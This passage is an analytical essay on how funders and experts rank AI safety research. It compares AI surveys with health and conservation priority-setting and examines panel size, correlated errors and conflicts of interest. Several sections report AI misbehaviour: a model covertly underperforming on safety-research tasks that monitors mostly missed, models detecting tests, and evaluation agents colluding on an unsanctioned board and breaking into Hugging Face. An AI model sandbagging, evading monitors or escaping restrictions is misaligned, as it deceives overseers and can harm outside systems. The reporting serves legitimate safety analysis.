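Twelve of the 13 headings have a clear counterpart in the 2026 version, which adds two headings, one on controlling and evaluating highly capable systems and one on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The outline of the field therefore changed little during a year of rapid progress.

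This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The 2026 version started from the 2025 text, and all eight members of the original committee sat on the new committee of 14. People who edit a document tend to keep its structure. The headings are also so broad that almost any new problem fits under one of them. "Verification" would probably still be a usable heading after another ten years of progress, but a funder couldn't use it to choose between verification projects.

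The problems under the headings changed much more than the headings did. In 2025 the needs listed under benchmarks were better tests and ways to stop developers gaming them. By 2026 some models could detect that they were being tested and behave differently, which had already undermined some evaluations. Researchers now need tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. A foundation that funded "benchmarks" in 2025 would have chosen a heading that lasted, but it could have paid for tests that newer models can detect.

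The 2026 version also puts new emphasis on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A developer can monitor a closed model and block dangerous requests, but can do neither once someone runs an open model on their own computers. Safeguards inside the model therefore become more valuable as open models become more dangerous. One such safeguard is removing hazardous material from the training data, which the 2026 version calls the hardest safeguard to strip out after release.

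The survey by O'Brien and colleagues can be checked against the same developments. The areas it ranked highest after forecasting, such as tests for weapons, hacking and deception, were still prominent in the 2026 version, which reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The survey also placed every area of research on interactions between many AI agents in its top 30, and the 2026 version covers agents much more than the earlier one did.

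The survey looks worse on safeguards for open models. Its respondents ranked auditing and filtering training data 38th out of 76 areas, and targeted changes to a model's behaviour, such as making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, 67th. The list had no area specifically for open-weight models. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research received too few ratings to be ranked, yet less than two years later METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

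The survey's successes show that an ageing list can keep much of its value, though they are weak evidence of foresight because weapons, hacking and deception were already major concerns in 2024. Rapid changes in AI capabilities make a ranking of broad research areas less useful, mainly by leaving gaps in it. They do more damage to a ranking of specific projects, because new models can make some of those projects pointless within a year. Funders therefore face a trade-off, since the specific items that would help them most also go out of date first.

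### What $10 million buys

Tractability scores may go out of date sooner than importance scores. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant advances in an area. AI systems now do part of the research, so the amount of work that sum buys changes over time.

AI makes some kinds of research cheaper than others. Suppose it cuts the cost of programming to a tenth and changes nothing else. A $10 million project that spends 80% of its budget on programming would then cost $2.8 million, while a $10 million theoretical project that spends 20% on programming would cost $8.2 million. The same $10 million would therefore buy about 3.6 times as much of the first kind of work as before, but only 1.2 times as much of the second. Scorers who had judged the two equally tractable should now rate the programming-heavy project higher.

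Respondents in early 2025 had little reason to make this adjustment. In a METR experiment from about that time, experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that the tools had begun to speed developers up. A respondent who expected no help from AI and one who expected a great deal would have been rating different projects in answer to the same question.

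By late 2026 AI was helping with more than programming. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. On a simple reading, the company is improving its models twice as fast as before, and without AI assistance it would be improving them only about 1.2 times as fast. But safety researchers may gain much less from the same models, because a typical grant recipient has far less computing power than Anthropic and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

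METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. If this pattern holds, AI will first reduce the cost of research with measurable results, such as building tests and monitors. Those areas already had the highest scores in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, so a new survey might put them even further ahead. They would not necessarily be the best use of a grant, because once a test is cheap to build, developers and other funders are more likely to pay for it anyway. A foundation might achieve more by funding work that still depends on scarce people. The survey's tractability question does not capture this difference, because it covers what extra money would achieve in an area but not whether someone else would soon provide it.

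Organisers can reduce the problem by specifying a result instead of a budget. They could ask what it would cost to build a monitor that meets a stated standard, using the AI tools available on a given date. When the tools improve, specialists can revise the cost estimate without asking everyone again how important the monitor is. This won't work for research whose result nobody can specify in advance.

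### Faster and more frequent exercises

Health researchers have also had to set priorities while the facts were changing. The World Health Organization met with researchers about the new coronavirus on 11 and 12 February 2020 and published a research roadmap in March. Organisers can therefore produce a usable list within weeks when they have to, but parts of it will quickly go out of date. After regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines that December, researchers who had been asking whether a vaccine was possible could study how long its protection lasted. This was not a failure of the list, because the earlier question lost its priority when researchers answered it.

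AI safety organisers could save a lot of time without rushing their experts. If Saeri and colleagues had released the basic ratings a month after the last round, the first answers would have been about three months old at release instead of nine. The full analysis could have followed. Shortening O'Brien and colleagues' survey would have done more harm. In February 2025, they noticed that some categories had few responses and invited another 45 specialists, whom a two-week survey would have missed.

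Conservationists deal with change by repeating the exercise. William Sutherland and colleagues have published a horizon scan of emerging conservation issues every year since 2010. A yearly scan would help AI safety researchers notice gaps like the one on open-weight models, but time horizons can double more than three times between scans at the newer rate. Somebody would also still have to score the new issues against the existing priorities to decide which old ones a funder should drop.

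O'Brien and colleagues propose a "live" survey that organisers would update continuously and respondents could add research areas to. Saeri and colleagues suggest asking experts again as capabilities change. Repeated surveys would give funders newer opinions and show whether experts had changed their minds.

It would be hard to find enough people to keep a live ranking stable. The AI survey took about ten minutes for each category, and after several reminders only about a tenth of the invited researchers had rated anything. With so few ratings, a live ranking would move even when nothing had happened. Four people rated the tractability of the top area, forecasting new capabilities. If one of them had given a rating one point lower, the mean would have dropped from 4.25 to 4.00 and the promise score from 21.25 to 20.00, moving the area from first place to third. A funder who checked the ranking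 each month could easily mistake a shift caused by one rater's mood for a real change in the field.

It would be more practical to repeat the full survey every year or so and re-score only the affected areas in between. The organisers would name in advance the events that trigger a new round, such as an open-weight model reaching a certain level of hacking ability. They could also collect scores for several possible levels of capability before any of them is reached. The same respondents should take part each time where possible, because a change in who responds could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

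### Language models as participants

Language models could remove almost all of the delay, since a model can score 105 research areas in minutes and do it again the next day. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (2024), Song, Adeloye and colleagues compared ChatGPT's priorities with those of a CHNRI panel of 42 experts. The experts scored 163 research ideas, and ChatGPT produced and ranked 14 priorities of its own. The researchers found strong similarities between the two lists, as well as clear differences. They judged that ChatGPT's priorities were based more on theory and the experts' more on recent practical experience.

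The similarities do not show that either list was right, because ChatGPT had learned from a large body of writing about pandemics, some of it probably by people who think like the panel. The differences matter more for AI safety, because an ageing list does not reflect recent experience. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than the one in that comparison, and organisers can give them the latest papers to read. But an expert may know about unpublished failed experiments that a model working from public documents will miss.

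Asking the same model many times doesn't create a panel either. If the errors in its answers have a correlation of 0.9, averaging fifty answers reduces the variance only to 0.9 + 0.1/50 = 0.902 of a single answer's variance. Using models from different companies may help, but they learn from much of the same text. That text includes published priority lists, so a model may repeat last year's ranking with high confidence.

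Models are easier to trust with tasks that support the scoring, where people can check the results. For example, they could find duplicate ideas among those that experts submit to a CHNRI exercise. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help with summarising their experts' written comments and with their analysis code, and checked the output themselves. A model could also search new papers each month for results that affect an item on the list, and send that item back to the specialists who scored it.

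## Threats that have not yet occurred

Faster priority-setting exercises would give scorers newer facts about AI systems, but no data on disasters that have never happened. Nobody has killed a million people with a pathogen designed by AI, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Scorers rating research on childhood pneumonia, by contrast, can look up how many children died of it last year. Critics of the borrowed methods argue that without such records, scores for much AI safety research are only guesses.

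### Rare, unprecedented and merely possible harms

When a harm has occurred only a few times, its base rate (how often it has happened in the past) is an imprecise estimate of its true rate. Since 1918, three influenza pandemics and COVID-19 have each killed roughly a million people or more. Four such pandemics in about 109 years give a base rate of 3.7% a year. If these pandemics occur at random, four cases are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 9% a year.

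People have observed or understand the steps that would lead to unprecedented harms. No terrorist has started a pandemic, with or without AI, but terrorists have tried to make biological weapons, laboratories have built viruses from scratch, and researchers know a lot about how diseases spread. An analyst can estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates, although an error in any estimate carries through to the result.

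A merely possible harm involves at least one step that nobody has observed, and experts may disagree about whether that step can happen. Examples are an AI system taking over the world and AI systems suffering.

Critics who think the lack of a record defeats the scoring methods have to defend this argument:

1. Scores can forecast which research will prevent the most harm only if scorers know roughly how often the harm occurs, how much similar measures have reduced it, and where past judgements went wrong.
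2. For threats that have not yet occurred, scorers know none of this.
3. Organisers cannot realistically supply a substitute.
4. So the scores cannot forecast which research on these threats will prevent the most harm.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence about its frequency. People have used capable chatbots for about four years, and no AI disaster has killed a million people. Even if the chance of one were 50% a year, there would still be about a 6% chance of four years without one. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with similar confidence would take almost 300 years without such a disaster, and AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

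Measuring the benefit of research is just as hard. In a vaccine trial, researchers give the vaccine to some people and not to others, then count the cases in each group. Research that cut the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.99% would prevent one disaster every 10,000 years on average, and no trial could detect that.

Forecasters of such threats also get almost no feedback. Suppose one puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%. After ten years without a disaster, the odds that the second is right have improved by only about 9%, so both could finish their careers without learning who was wrong. CHNRI scorers also seldom learn whether the research ideas they favoured worked, but health researchers keep counting deaths, so they can at least discover that they overrated the threat from a disease.

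### Where two projects tie

Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and a funder can pay either for research that cuts its annual chance by 1% (from 5% to 4.95%, for example) or for research that saves 100 lives a year now. If the annual chance is *p*, the disaster research saves 1,000,000 × 0.01 × *p* = 10,000*p* lives a year on average. The two projects save the same number of lives when *p* is 1%. If *p* is 0.1%, the disaster research saves 10 lives a year, and if *p* is 10%, it saves 1,000.

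How much the research would reduce the chance of disaster is usually a guess too. If it reduced the chance by a tenth instead of a hundredth, the projects would rank equally at an annual chance of disaster of 0.1%. If it reduced the chance by only a thousandth, they would rank equally at 10%.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was above 5% for all 24 risks, even assuming pragmatic efforts against them. An annual chance of 1% is slightly lower, at about 4.9% over five years. Taken literally, the panel's averages would favour the disaster research for every risk.

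But a loss of $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe for the panel, even if fewer than a million people died. On present trends, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5% over five years, or 4.7% a year. If only one in ten of these catastrophes would kill a million people, the annual chance of a disaster that deadly would be just under 0.5%, and the research that saves 100 lives a year would be better.

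A panel's average estimate can also be on the opposite side of the break-even probability from most of its members' estimates. If nine experts put the five-year chance at 1% and a tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9%. A funder would choose the disaster research based on that average, but not based on the median of 1%. Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

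The panel disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe for dangerous capabilities, misaligned AI systems, the concentration of power and AI welfare than for some other risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these estimates to the lack of historical base rates. They say that past cases can partly anchor estimates for some risks, such as cybercrime.

A lack of precedents probably explains part of the disagreement among experts. But they also disagreed about the concentration of power, which has many precedents, including dictatorships and monopolies. They may have had different views on which precedents were relevant. For AI welfare, confusion about the question would have made the answers vary more even if everyone had known the same history.

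### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It compared experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The 169 participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes, and could earn money by persuading others.

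The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI. AI specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

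The tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, a much stricter definition than that of Saeri and colleagues. For a disaster of that size, the two projects in the example are equally good if the annual chance is 0.00125%. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Spread over the eight years after the tournament, that is 0.00125% a year, which would make the two projects equally good. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates as high as 0.35% by 2030, which would make the disaster research 35 times as good as the alternative.

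The choice also depends on when the disaster research would help. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, with nearly all of the risk coming after 2030. In their forecasts, the average annual chance is about 24 times as high between 2030 and 2100 as it is before 2030. A funder who trusted these forecasts would be indifferent between the two projects if the disaster research only worked until 2030, but would strongly prefer the disaster research if its benefit came later.

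Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation, but a simpler one is that they expected AI to become dangerous only later. Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format of written exchanges between mostly anonymous team members. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies.

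How organisers ask about small probabilities can matter even more than whom they ask. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. But even a much smaller effect could move an estimate past the point where the options tie.

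The tournament also included questions about the near future, so the institute could later check some of the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Superforecasters had also put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached that level in July 2025.

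This is a reason to give AI experts more weight on the pace of AI progress, but a weaker reason to accept their estimates of catastrophe, because experts may expect too much change in general. For example, experts on climate technology expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so a funder could not work out which estimate of AI catastrophe to believe by picking the most accurate forecasters.

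Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as supporters of CHNRI would expect. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and individual forecasters did not even beat a rule that predicted no change. Such rules do well partly because most unlikely events don't happen. Someone who predicts every year that a disaster with a 1% annual chance will not occur has a 90% chance of a perfect record after ten years, but those predictions would not help anyone prepare for the disaster.

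### Ranking research on the next pandemic

Health researchers also set priorities for events that have not occurred. In the CHNRI exercise on pandemic preparedness that Song and colleagues compared with ChatGPT's list, the organisers could not count deaths from a future pandemic, so they changed the criterion for disease burden. The new criterion was whether the research could markedly reduce the impact of "a new pandemic" on patients, carers and society.

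The experts answered this speculative question confidently. Research on the role of primary care scored 95 out of 100 on the new criterion, and none of the 20 leading ideas scored below 70. Their confidence doesn't show that they were right, but the rewording removed the need to know how likely a pandemic was, because scorers assumed that one would happen. If one project would cut deaths in the next pandemic by 2% and another by 1%, the first is better whether the annual chance of a pandemic is 10% or 0.1%.

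AI safety organisers could likewise tell scorers to assume that someone will attempt a biological attack with help from AI, and then ask which research would most reduce the deaths. Scorers need base rates mainly when they compare research on different threats. Organisers can therefore often manage without a base rate, which makes the third premise of the critics' argument partly false. Scorers must still judge how well the research would work.

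Scorers who assume the event will happen must also imagine it, and they tend to imagine the most recent event of its kind. Song and colleagues saw the influence of COVID-19 in their results. The top idea was about making vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, and four of the top 20 concerned supplies of medical goods. Experience of COVID-19 is valuable if the next pandemic resembles it, but less useful if the next disease spreads through water or if nobody can make a vaccine for it.

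Exercises that rank pathogens also rely heavily on the past. Pulik, Sadler and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them in *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens*. Ten considered how common a disease was, for example whether anyone had reported it in the region in the last ten years. A pathogen that has never infected anyone scores low on this criterion, however dangerous it might be. Rabies and influenza appeared most often, on ten lists each. Rabies kills many people in poorer countries, but it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it hardly ever spreads between people.

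Two of the 13 lists left a place for an unknown pathogen. The World Health Organization's term for this is "Disease X", a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. Researchers cannot test a vaccine against Disease X, but they can study a well-understood member of each major family of viruses, which gives them methods and knowledge to adapt if a related virus appears. For example, research on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS helped developers design COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

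Most priority-setting for outbreaks still concerns known diseases. Antonio, Pulik and colleagues (2025) found 125 publications that set research priorities for dangerous pathogens (*Research prioritisation in preparedness for and response to outbreaks of high-consequence pathogens*). Seven focused on Disease X, a placeholder name for a disease not yet known, while 78 were about the virus that causes COVID-19. Only 6% of the publications included plans to monitor progress on the priorities. Pulik and colleagues likewise found no published plan for evaluating any of the 13 pathogen rankings.

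Health researchers also rank research on threats that have not yet occurred, so AI safety is not unusual in having to plan for them. But pandemic planning does not prove that priority-setting methods work, because health researchers have not shown that these rankings pick the most useful research.

### Horizon scans after ten years

Conservationists have a better record of checking. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) describes the failure that led to their horizon scans. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking, and organised the first global scan in 2009.

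In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed what had happened to the panel's 15 issues. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon say that almost all the issues have grown in importance. That slightly overstates the result, but 11 of 15 issues having at least moderate effects is still good for a panel that deliberately chose obscure topics.

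The review doesn't show how many important issues the panel missed. A panel could get 11 out of 15 issues right and still overlook the most important one, as conservationists did with biofuels. Sutherland and colleagues measured each issue's development by scientific papers and news coverage, and the scan itself may have encouraged both. Several of the reviewers had helped run the original scan.

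*Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010* lists 15 issues but does not rank them by importance, so it is not evidence that experts can rank unseen threats. Many of the issues had also already begun. In 2009 there was already plastic in the oceans, and researchers were trying to grow meat in laboratories. Panels that notice small developments early may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of something that has not begun.

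Even so, AI safety researchers could copy both the scan and the review. The conservation scans have an annual budget of only £9,000. The field changes so quickly that a review after two or three years would probably be enough, and it should include the issues the panel considered and rejected.

### What AI lacks, and what it has

The main difference is that health researchers can learn from related cases. A new virus usually belongs to a known family, infects people through a route doctors have seen before, and causes an epidemic that fits familiar mathematical models. Estimates based on past pandemics, though imprecise, are also precise enough to settle some decisions. If the annual chance of a pandemic that kills a million people is between 1% and 9%, research that reduces that chance by a hundredth saves at least as many expected lives as research that saves 100 lives a year. There is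 no comparable range for AI disasters.

Outbreaks also let researchers test their work. For example, researchers identified an effective Ebola vaccine during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 (Antonio, Chepkirui and colleagues, 2024, *Scoping review protocol on research prioritisation for preparedness and response to outbreaks*). No one would want to wait for an AI catastrophe to test a safeguard, and the worst kind would leave no survivors to learn from it.

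AI researchers can run the same test on a model thousands of times, while epidemiologists can't release a virus to see what happens. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), for example, OpenAI compared how its GPT-6 Astra model handled matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. Tests like this let researchers measure how often a model behaves in a worrying way and whether a new monitor catches it.

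Such experiments are like studying a known virus to prepare for an unknown relative. Coronavirus researchers have good biological reasons to expect related viruses to behave alike, but AI researchers have weaker reasons to assume that a more capable model will misbehave in the same way as today's models, especially if it can tell that it is being tested.

The lack of past cases makes a ranking of research on a single threat, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, less reliable but still usable. A ranking across threats cannot serve as a forecast when credible estimates of a threat's probability fall on both sides of the value at which it would rank equally with another. It would still be a record of expert opinion.

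### What the incidents of 2026 add

The first real cases of some AI threats occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

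These cases are strong evidence that agents can get past restrictions and cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. Before July, a scorer could reasonably have treated a large break-in by a developer's own agents as speculation. The cases are weaker evidence that AI systems will seek lasting power. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and an agent with that aim has little reason to take over anything once it has the answer.

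The incidents provide almost no evidence about several other threats on the Delphi panel's list. For example, they don't show whether AI will help a government become a dictatorship or whether AI systems can suffer. The table compares four threats by what has already happened and what nobody has yet seen.

| Threat | Closest cases so far | Not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and cybercrime using AI | Frequent, with measurable losses | A single attack with catastrophic losses |
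| Agents escaping their restrictions | The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's cases | Agents that people cannot stop |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Biological attacks without AI | A mass-casualty attack in which AI made the difference |
| AI takeover | Small breaches of control | An AI system that gains and keeps power over people |

Even for escaping agents, the new cases do not yet provide a base rate. The 700 agents were in contact with one another, so they are closer to one event than to 700. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how often agents could have broken out but did not, which developers know much better than outsiders do. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training, and Anthropic suspended it for internal evaluations, so the rate in early 2026 may be a poor guide to 2027.

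Engineers who study nuclear reactors and aircraft also have few disasters to learn from, so they study near misses. They estimate how often a dangerous fault occurs and multiply that by the chance that every remaining safeguard fails. Suppose serious break-ins by AI agents happen twice a year. If one in a thousand would lead to a disaster that kills a million people, the annual chance of such a disaster is 0.2%, and the funder in the earlier example should choose the research that saves 100 lives a year. If one in a hundred would, the annual chance is about 2%, and the disaster research is better. Counting incidents only helps estimate how often break-ins happen. To estimate how many would end in disaster, investigators also need to record how far the agents got each time, what stopped them, and whether the same safeguard would stop a more capable model.

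## A small pool of experts with ties to developers

Developers hold most of the records such an investigation would need and employ some of the people who best understand those records. Critics of the borrowed methods say the same is true of AI safety in general, and that the field has too few independent experts to produce a trustworthy ranking.

This complaint combines three problems. Too few people may rate each item, which makes any ranking imprecise. The raters may all make the same mistakes, which mainly makes forecasts less accurate. Some raters may also gain from the result, which mainly makes decisions unfair. Organisers can solve one problem and still have the others. For example, a panel of 500 people who all worked for developers would be large but would not be independent of them.

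### Three or four ratings

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people to take part, and 53 responded. They made 546 assessments, about ten each, across 105 research areas. Each area received an average of only 5.2 assessments, and the top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities, received three or four.

Averages of so few ratings depend heavily on who happened to answer. If individual ratings have a variance of 1, the average of four has a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the average of 50. The tractability scores of the top ten areas range from 4.00 to 4.33, a spread smaller than that standard error of 0.5.

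Areas with few ratings also tend to end up at the top or bottom of a ranking, because one or two unusual answers can move them a long way. Four of the top five areas in the survey, and all of the bottom four, had no more than four ratings on either criterion. Statisticians often correct for this by adding a few imaginary average ratings to every item, which affect an item's score more when it has fewer real ratings. If each area received four extra ratings of 3.5 on both criteria, forecasting would fall from 21.25 to 16.1. Detecting hidden capabilities, which 16 people rated, would fall only from 18.59 to 17.2, and monitoring AI agents, which nine people rated, from 19.70 to 17.2, so both would overtake forecasting. The size of the correction is a matter of judgement, but a funder should be wary of ranking an area first if it would lose that place after the correction.

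Of the 29 areas with too few ratings to rank, 24 make up five entire categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. One of the unranked areas is methods for reducing the concentration of power through AI. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel ranked the concentration of power fourth for severity, and 23.5% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns, a larger share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. A funder who read both studies would learn that experts consider this risk among the most severe, but not whether technical research on it is promising.

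### How many scorers are enough?

Yoshida and colleagues tested this with the 91 people who had scored 205 ideas on newborn health. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random samples, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full panel's.

| Scorers in the sample | Typical number of ideas shared with the full panel's top 20 |
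|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

With 45 scorers, the typical correlation with the full panel's ranking of all 205 ideas reached 0.95. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a stable result, although they admit that their standard of 15 shared ideas out of 20 was arbitrary. They also compared each sample with the panel it came from, and two separate panels of 55 would probably agree less closely. Even so, their smallest sample was about four times as large as the group that rated the top area in the AI survey.

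Early health exercises often fell short of this standard too. Rudan recalls that six experts scored the 63 ideas in the first CHNRI exercise, in South Africa. The next two exercises had 24 and 20 scorers, and the World Health Organization's five exercises on child deaths had between 13 and 45. With six scorers, one person changing an answer from no to yes raises an idea's score on that criterion by 17 points. AI safety is not unusual in relying on a few people, but nobody has shown that the six South African experts chose well. Unlike the respondents to the AI survey, they at least all scored the same list, so a harsh scorer lowered the scores of all the ideas, not just some.

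The Delphi study had far more raters, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. Only environmental harm and AI welfare had fewer than 50. But the estimates were still imprecise. About 80 experts rated the concentration of power, and the 95% confidence interval for their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

The AI survey's design contributed as much to its shortage of ratings as the size of the field did. With each person rating ten areas, O'Brien and colleagues would have needed about 510 respondents, nearly everyone they invited, to get 50 ratings for every area. Fifty people rating the whole list would have produced the same number. Each would have made 210 judgements, compared with the 1,025 that CHNRI organisers asked of every scorer in the newborn-health exercise. Many AI specialists would have to leave some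 areas blank, but shortening the list would still help more than inviting more people.

The number of invitations also roughly indicates how many experts organisers can find. O'Brien and colleagues identified 515 people for a survey of technical research. Saeri and colleagues, who also wanted specialists in policy and ethics, invited 826 through the channels they could track, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Neither list is a complete count of the field, and some people may be on both.

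A low response rate can bias a score even when the number of answers is adequate. Suppose 10% of invited researchers respond and rate an area 4.5 on average, while the rest would have rated it 3.5. The published score is 4.5, but the average for everyone invited would be 3.6. If half had responded, with the same gap between the two groups, the average for everyone would be 4.0 and the error would be about half as large. Sending ten times as many invitations would not reduce the error if the same kind of person kept answering. Yoshida and colleagues could not detect this self-selection because they could resample only people who had taken part.

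### When 53 people count as five

Correlated errors can make a large panel worth only a few independent raters. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters' errors, *n* raters count as:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If all 53 respondents had rated the same area and *r* were 0.2, the effective sample size would be 53 / (1 + 52 × 0.2) = 53 / 11.4 = 4.6, so the 53 people would count as about five. The table shows how the effective sample size depends on *r* for the smallest and largest groups in the AI studies.

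| Average correlation (*r*) | 4 raters count as | 53 raters count as | 163 raters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 53 | 163 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 14.7 | 17.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five independent raters, and a panel of four is equivalent to 2.5. If AI safety researchers share many of their errors, the small number of ratings matters less for a forecast than it first appears.

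The formula overstates the effect of shared errors on rankings. If every specialist overestimates every danger by the same amount, the order stays the same. Shared errors can change the order only when they favour some items over others, as a general enthusiasm for tests and benchmarks would.

The way organisers recruited people gives some reason to think that *r* is well above zero in AI safety. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited lead authors whose papers were cited as good examples in the team's own list of research areas. Of the respondents who described their expertise, 84% named machine learning or computer science, and 7% named public policy. The team thinks the many machine learning academics may have tilted the results towards topics popular in their discipline. Saeri and colleagues asked participants to nominate colleagues, which helps to find experts but can also fill a panel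 with people who agree with each other. Their panel covered a wider range of subjects, but 79% of it came from Europe or North America.

In the newborn-health exercise, scores differed widely by where scorers lived. The median score for equity was 48 among scorers in rich countries and 72 among those in poorer ones. For reducing disease burden, the medians were 32 and 54. A panel from rich countries alone could have produced a stable ranking that gave no sign of this difference. Scores differed much less by occupation. Researchers and other participants, such as policymakers and health practitioners, had medians within five points of each other on every criterion. Their top 20 lists shared only ten ideas, but chance probably explains much of that mismatch because there were only 30 non-researchers.

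Rudan reports that some later CHNRI exercises look for clusters of scorers who answer alike. This would be useful in AI safety, but it works only if scorers rate many of the same items. Organisers could ask everyone to rate the same ten areas before moving on to their specialities. They could then use the shared ratings to find such clusters and to see which scorers are generous or harsh.

### Employers, funders and favourite subjects

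Of the 227 Delphi panel experts who gave their type of employer, nine (4%) worked for a frontier AI company, 102 for a university and 54 for another research organisation. If all nine had rated a risk one point lower than they believed it to be, its mean severity rating would have fallen by only 0.04. That could change the order of the top five risks, which have similar scores, but it is too small to hide a serious danger. The panel also gave developers of general-purpose AI some of the highest responsibility ratings on nearly every risk, which would be surprising if developers had controlled the result.

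Nine people are too few to show whether company staff answer differently from other experts. If individual severity scores have a standard deviation of one point, a comparison between nine employees and 218 other experts could easily miss a difference of half a point. The comparison would be even weaker for any single risk, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, about half the respondents who described their jobs were academics and over a quarter worked in industry research. The industry researchers may number only a dozen, and they rated different areas, so the effect of their employers would be just as hard to isolate.

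Experts can also have ties to developers beyond their current employment. A professor may have a grant from a developer, and someone who has left a company may still own its shares. The published breakdowns for the two surveys cover employers but not grants or shareholdings.

Researchers who have never worked for a developer can still depend on funders with a stake in one. Open Philanthropy had funded or offered to fund work in all four promising areas that O'Brien and colleagues discuss in detail. They also mention the donor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in that round. This does not show that either of them steers grants to suit Anthropic. The Delphi study had a different kind of sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but, according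 to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the analysis. The panel rated finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors, but it is not obvious what a bank would gain from that.

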